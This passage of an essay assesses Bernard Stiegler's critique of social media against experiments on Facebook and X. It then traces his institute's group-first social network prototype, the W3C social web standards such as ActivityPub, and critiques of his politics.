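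In a 2012 interview that Hall quotes, Stiegler compared the change to the rise of the University of Bologna, the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. Hall points out that Stiegler nevertheless kept publishing long printed books under his own name, as if he still worked in the age of print. Stiegler could still be right, since someone can describe a change before adapting to it. But scholars can't use a comparison with earlier changes in writing to work out which of their present methods will fail, or what should replace them.

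### When people leave, or the feed changes

Experiments can test part of the claim that the web destroys an associated milieu. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited 2,743 American Facebook users. Among those willing to leave for about $100, they paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also became less politically polarised and knew less about the news.

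People who gave up the site spent more time with family and friends, which supports Stiegler's fear that it displaces other social life. They also watched more television, which fits his view less well, since he blamed television for emptying that life in the first place. Their mood improved but they knew less about the news. This fits the idea of the pharmakon, because both effects came from giving up the same site.

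*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott and a bigger team, reports smaller effects from a larger trial of more than 35,000 people before the 2020 American election. The team compared users who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with users who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An average effect this small doesn't suggest that most users were in serious trouble, though it could hide larger effects in some people.

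For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues instead changed the feed, randomly assigning nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the ranked feed used the site more and became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues that Republicans stress. Moving people off the ranked feed produced no comparable change in the other direction. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving it. This is close to what Stiegler feared from recorded relationships, since a ranking that users had no part in making left traces in their lists of followed accounts, and those accounts continued to influence them. But party identification and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

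These trials change the experience of a few people while almost everyone around them carries on as before, but Stiegler's argument concerns whole groups. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to studying whole groups in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), which used Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges from 2004. When Facebook reached a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to colleges that didn't have it yet. The evidence pointed to unfavourable comparisons with other students as a cause. Facebook then had profiles and lists of friends but no ranked news feed, so ranking can't explain all of the harm.

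None of these studies measures disindividuation. A mood score doesn't show whether people have become less able to agree on shared rules, and a study lasting a few weeks can't show how growing up with a feed affects a child's attention or the ties between generations. In Ars Industrialis' *Biopower, psychopower and the logic of the scapegoat*, Stiegler objects that much research on attention looks for causes in the brain when they are mostly technical, social and economic. He may be right, but his larger claims remain untested. Researchers could come closer to testing them by following clubs or school classes for several years and recording whether the members still make and change their own rules.

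### Costs the user doesn't see

Even if every user of a site were thriving, the people who mine the materials for its equipment, assemble it and scrap it might not be. Kemper (2022), in *The Environment and Frictionless Technology*, argues that Derrida and Stiegler overlook this possibility. They look for both remedy and poison in a technology's effects on its user's memory, perception or desire, but the user may get the remedy and someone else the poison. In response to the title of Stiegler's main book on the pharmakon, *What Makes Life Worth Living*, Kemper asks, "what about the lives of others?" Kemper's example is Amazon's Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions, which depends on hazardous lithium mining in Bolivia and Chile and on large amounts of water and energy to train its AI.

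He adds that designers now hide these harms by making products "frictionless", so that users barely notice the technology or anything that keeps it running. This is a serious problem for Stiegler because he thinks people have to attend to a technology to take care of it. A well-designed device could leave its owner calm, focused and sociable while hiding the mines that supplied its materials.

A follower of Stiegler could reply by citing Petit (2021), who reads him as treating the ecological and technological questions as one and refusing to separate the ecology of attention from that of the natural environment. Stiegler told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that a water technology can be very good for an industrial society and yet destroy an economy in India, so the same technology can be a remedy in one place and a poison in another. According to Fitzpatrick, his late work also addressed the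 Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch defined by human impact on the planet.

So Stiegler's theory can include these harms, but it doesn't trace them. Sy Taffel did, in the same issue of *Culture Machine* as "Relational Ecology". According to Crogan and Kinsley, he followed electronics from the trade in coltan, a metal ore, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, through factory work at Foxconn in China, to the dangerous dismantling of discarded devices. Taffel's cases also show a limit of comparing platforms by what their users can see and change. Wikipedia does best on that comparison, but it also runs on servers, and being able to edit an article doesn't give the people who dismantle old servers any say in how that work reaches them.

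## What did Stiegler's circle try to build, and what became of it?

For a few years, Stiegler's institute, IRI, tried to build a social network whose members could work out their own rules and meanings. Yuk Hui and Harry Halpin, who worked with him there, designed the network and described it in a chapter of the *Unlike Us Reader*, the 2013 collection that also contains "The Most Precious Good".

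### Dots, lines and projects

Hui and Halpin trace social networking sites back to Jacob Moreno, a psychologist who studied a reform school in New York State where girls kept running away. Moreno asked the girls whom they wanted to sit next to, then drew each girl as a dot and each choice as a line. From this drawing, called a sociogram, he saw that the school had put girls who clashed in the same dormitories. He proposed new dormitory assignments, and fewer girls ran away.

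Hui and Halpin object that in a picture like Moreno's, individuals come first and a group is only the sum of the lines between them, whereas Simondon held that a person and a group take shape together. Facebook also starts with individuals. Its basic unit is the personal profile, and a Facebook group is another dot for people to connect to.

Hui and Halpin object to the picture of a network rather than the mathematics. A computer can also draw a choir as a dot with a line to each singer, and Moreno used his sociogram to rearrange groups. But the picture influences what designers ask users about first, and they wanted designers to ask about the group before the individual.

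Suppose the tenants of a block want their landlord to repair the heating. On Facebook, each tenant opens an account, fills in a profile and looks for friends, and one of them may later start a group. On a group-first site, they would sign up through a project to get the heating repaired, because nobody could use the full site without belonging to a project. The tenants would agree on a goal, which they could revise, and post updates to a shared timeline instead of their own profiles. They would also have tools for the work, such as a shared editor for writing a letter and a list of who had promised to do what. If the block next door had the same landlord, the two projects could merge. Members could use pseudonyms, and encryption would prevent even the people running the server from reading their files.

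Many programmers hoped to beat Facebook with decentralised social networks, which run on many independently operated servers. Hui and Halpin thought decentralisation would not be enough, and cited the Like button as a warning. Facebook based the button on RDF, an open data format that supporters of a decentralised web had championed. Other websites used RDF to describe their pages, but the button sent the record of who liked what to Facebook's own database.

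The group-first design leaves little room for friendship without a purpose. Flaubert's two clerks, for example, had no project when they met on a bench, so they could hardly have joined. In Aristotle's terms, a project brings together people who are useful to one another, and they may or may not come to care for each other. The design addresses Stiegler's complaint that Facebook lacked tools for working out shared meanings, but it doesn't meet the needs of young adults who just want company.

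### The prototype

Halpin led the work at IRI under Stiegler's direction, with help from interns. As Halpin and Lovink describe it, the prototype, called "Social Web", started from Crabgrass, open-source software by the activist collective Riseup. Crabgrass let people form small, invitation-only groups that shared a timeline, wikis, forums and files, but everyone in a group had to be on the same server. IRI used XMPP, an open standard for instant messaging, so that people in groups on different servers could discuss, edit and tag texts and recordings together.

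The developers planned to add shared annotation of video. IRI already had a program for this, Lignes de temps ("timelines"), which divides a film into shots and lets viewers attach notes to them. The philosopher Anne Alombert, who wrote a book with Stiegler, explains in *De l’« ère post-média » à l’« ère post-vérité », et au-delà ?* (2023) that such software gives viewers some of the powers of a reader. Readers can stop, go back to a doubtful argument and compare the start of a text with its end. They can also reply, because anyone who has learned to read has also learned to write. Television viewers had to keep up with the programme, and most did not know how to make one.

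If the tenants film a meeting with their landlord, one of them can mark the minute in which he promises repairs, and another can mark the same minute to point out that he gave no date. Both notes stay with the recording, and a tenant who missed the meeting can call up everything filed under "promises". Alombert contrasts this with YouTube, where she says viewers can comment on a video but cannot annotate it from within. This slightly overstates the difference, because a commenter can type a time that links to that moment, but YouTube's viewers can't file their comments under a shared set of categories.

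Stiegler called the larger aim a "hermeneutic web", after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. It would preserve disagreements that a count of likes leaves out. Alombert says the term refers to a set of design principles, not an existing device. The failure of one prototype therefore doesn't necessarily refute the idea, but it remains untested, and nobody knows whether large numbers of people would bother to annotate.

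### From neuropower to noopolitics

Stiegler explained the politics behind the project in March 2013, at the Amsterdam conference where he predicted "neuropower". His response was "noopolitics", from *nous*, Greek for "mind". In a passage that Halpin and Lovink quote, he says societies should exercise this power over brains "on themselves and by themselves", instead of leaving it to industry.

Katía Truijen, who reported on the lecture for the organisers, writes that Stiegler divided the web's history into the age of the hyperlink, the age of the search engine and a coming age of collaborative and social networks. He modelled the third age on academic publishing and invoked the "republic of letters", the community of scholars who corresponded across early modern Europe. Members of a network would produce data and metadata critically, under explicit rules that they constantly debated. He said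 the web would need new languages for annotation, and that IRI was working on them.

Academic publishing is a demanding model for a social network. Scholars train for years to argue from evidence, and universities pay many of them to do it, whereas the tenants have to fit their annotations in after work. Academic publishing also involves the private ownership that Stiegler complained about in the same lecture. As Hall points out, academic authors commonly transfer to a publisher the right to sell their work.

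### What the standards bodies' records show

Halpin and Lovink see parts of the plan in several later standards. They write that Halpin started a set of social web standards at W3C and stepped down as large platforms gained influence there and W3C backed technology to restrict the copying of video. After that, they write, the standards "descended into bickering over technical details". Halpin took part in the events they describe, and their essay contains slips, such as dating Facebook's launch to 2003 instead of 2004.

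W3C's *Social Web Working Group Charter* (2014) confirms part of this. The group ran from July 2014 to February 2018, and the charter lists Halpin as a former staff contact. But the group did finish its work. Mercier's (2018) closure notice lists several published standards, including ActivityPub, which lets people on independently run servers follow one another and exchange posts. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who had spent most of three years on it, wrote in *ActivityPub is a W3C Recommendation* (2018) that she was relieved as well as elated, because it had not always been clear that they would succeed.

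Stiegler's influence is hard to find in ActivityPub. Halpin had already co-edited a W3C report on an open social web in December 2010, before the IRI project. *Unlikely Outcomes?* (Barocas, Gürses and colleagues), a chapter of the *Unlike Us Reader*, cites that report. One of the working group's chairs, Evan Prodromou, had founded identi.ca, an early network whose software let separate servers exchange posts, and ActivityPub grew out of a later program of his. ActivityPub doesn't use XMPP, the standard that IRI chose. *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) had already reported that a rival family of standards, which identi.ca used, was slowly overtaking XMPP. Mastodon, a program for running small social networks, was another influence. According to *Social Web Working Group Charter Extended* (Jia, 2017), the group asked for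 more time to take in feedback from Mastodon's community.

Mastodon and other software that uses ActivityPub make up the Fediverse, which Halpin and Lovink call a loose network of resistance to Facebook. As in the IRI plan, no single company owns it, and whoever runs a server can set its rules. But a newcomer to Mastodon still creates a personal profile and follows other people, so the Fediverse mostly keeps Moreno's network of dots and lines and spreads it over more servers. The standards do let groups post and have followers, and some forum software uses this feature. In December 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, began testing a connection between its network Threads and the Fediverse. This supports Hui and Halpin's warning that a dominant company can use open standards too.

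Programmers still use and revise these standards. A Social Web Incubator Community Group took over maintaining them after 2018. In January 2026, W3C chartered a new working group to run until January 2028 (Jia, 2026). Social Web Foundation's *New Social Web Working Group at W3C* (2026) refers to hundreds of implementers and millions of users, compared with about three billion for Facebook. The working group planned to release revised versions in the third quarter of 2026 that would still work with the old ones. Barrett (2026), whose company builds ActivityPub software, welcomed the group and called the existing standards "a solid foundation" in need of attention.

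Annotation has had less success. The W3C published standards for it in 2017, but Halpin and Lovink say none of the major browsers supported them. People who want to annotate web pages together generally need a separate tool, such as Hypothesis.

IRI's own project changed direction after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. According to Halpin and Lovink, Halpin and Stiegler set up NEXTLEAP, a project backed by the European Commission, to create a protocol for encrypted group messages. They call the result Message Layer Security. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023 as Messaging Layer Security (MLS). Engineers from Cisco, Mozilla and Meta helped write it, so NEXTLEAP was at most one of its sources.

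Halpin and Lovink count MLS among the "Stieglerian protocols" because it treats the group as the basic unit. But a group in MLS is a set of devices that share secret keys, which change when someone joins or leaves. MLS could stop a landlord from reading his tenants' messages, but it would not help the tenants agree on what to ask him for. MLS and ActivityPub may yet be used together. W3C's mailing list shows that people working on ActivityPub were holding meetings about end-to-end encryption in May 2026, and a draft from the community group uses MLS to provide it.

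### Why the prototype did not spread

Halpin and Lovink write that without continued funding, Stiegler could not employ the programmers needed to make the prototype competitive with Silicon Valley's easy-to-use software. More money might not have been enough. Narayanan and colleagues record that Diaspora, a decentralised rival to Facebook, raised more than $200,000 from the public, but its users gradually left. Google+ started slowly despite having all of Google's resources.

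A social network is also more useful the more of one's friends are on it. In *Unlikely Outcomes?*, Vincent Toubiana recalls that many people wanted to leave Facebook when it changed its default settings, but they had no obvious alternative and needed their friends to move to the same network. Arvind Narayanan adds that Facebook overtook MySpace by first attracting people who were not yet on any network. MySpace's members switched only once Facebook was about as popular. A later rival could not grow this way because so many people had already joined Facebook.

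Barocas and colleagues also doubt that decentralisation solves the problems people expect it to. It can make some of them worse. On a network of many servers, each has to trust the others to stop outgoing spam, and a spammer expelled from one server can set up another. Google+ warned members before they passed on a post that a friend had shared with only a few people, but the software people use on a decentralised network may not. Users who control their own data also have more decisions to make, and may have to install and maintain software. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Appendix to ‘Unlikely Outcomes’*, the computer scientist Sonja Buchegger replies that most of the problems she disputes are not specific to decentralisation. Barocas thinks such replies support his and his colleagues' argument that neither centralised nor decentralised systems easily escape these problems.

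Small groups avoid some of these difficulties. A group of twelve tenants needs only those twelve people to join, and strangers can't easily spam an invitation-only group. Hui and Halpin reported that Crabgrass and Lorea, a similar network popular with Spanish protesters, each had around 50,000 users and were growing steadily. They credited the networks' ties to existing movements and their tools for working together. Even these activists still used Facebook and Twitter for publicity, because they could reach the most people there.

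Halpin and Lovink conclude that the project came too early and that a digital network cannot replace a human one. Their second point is more convincing. Slack, a workplace messaging service, opened to the public in 2014, and many organisations soon adopted it. Its users join a workspace and share a stream of messages in each channel. So there was already demand for group-first software, though the company behind Slack kept control of its design. Riseup built Crabgrass for existing movements, whereas Halpin and Lovink mention no comparable community waiting for IRI's version.

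Barocas allows that such projects can succeed even if few people use them, because a working alternative shows that the dominant design is not inevitable.

### Better software or a different economy?

Tom Bunyard criticised the politics behind this kind of project in *Technoreformism* (2012), a review of Stiegler's *The Decadence of Industrial Democracies* (published in French in 2004). The review does not discuss the social web. Bunyard finds it contradictory that Stiegler blames capitalism's demand for profit for the calculation and impoverishment of desire, yet expects a better capitalism to revive it. Stiegler also counts nearly everyone as a proletarian, because nearly everyone has lost knowledge to machines. Bunyard objects that this removes the conflict between classes and leaves intellectuals to lead the recovery. Applied to IRI, his criticism would be that a new design for social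 networks does not remove the reasons the old ones were built.

Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, extends the charge to Stiegler's later economic proposals, although she quotes a late interview in which he said he wanted "to put down capitalism, for good". Those proposals show that he did not expect software to be enough. In *Préface de Bernard Stiegler* (2015), written for a book on peer-to-peer production, he called for a "contributive income" for people who develop their abilities and regularly use them in shared projects. He modelled it on the French scheme that supports performing-arts workers between jobs. He also wrote that the web and social networks would have to be reinvented, because they favoured data that computers could calculate with over what people could interpret. A contributive income might have paid for the kind of work that IRI could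 not fund, but a government would have had to be willing to introduce it.

Lemmens (2015), in *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*, defends Stiegler's decision to work through digital networks instead of withdrawing from them. He argues that politics now takes place on these networks and that, because they are two-way, they suit collective use better than television did. He sees free software and Wikipedia as early signs that people can recover knowledge this way. But Lemmens accepts part of Bunyard's criticism. He thinks Stiegler lacks an analysis of class, and he finds it "more than a bit naive" to rely on public authorities for the cure, because he expects it to come from below. IRI's experience gives this view some support. Its most useful starting point, Crabgrass, came from activists, while its later work depended on European funding and a consortium that included the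 big platforms.

Hall also notices how often Stiegler introduces a concept in his short book *Acting Out* with the words "I call", as if to mark it as his property. He wonders whether most readers would have heard of Stiegler if he had worked only through Ars Industrialis and his institutes. This is awkward for Stiegler, whose colleagues wanted to put the group before the individual profile. Hall admits that the same applies to most theorists, since academics in the humanities often need a book of their own to get a permanent job.

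One reply, suggested by Alombert's account of reading, is that a long written argument is a model for the hermeneutic web and not just a leftover from print, since Lignes de temps was meant to let viewers study a film as closely as readers can study a text. This defends linear writing but not single authorship, because readers can reread a jointly written text just as easily. Stiegler did move toward joint authorship with one of his last books, *Bifurquer* (2020), which he wrote with Alombert and others in a collective called Internation.
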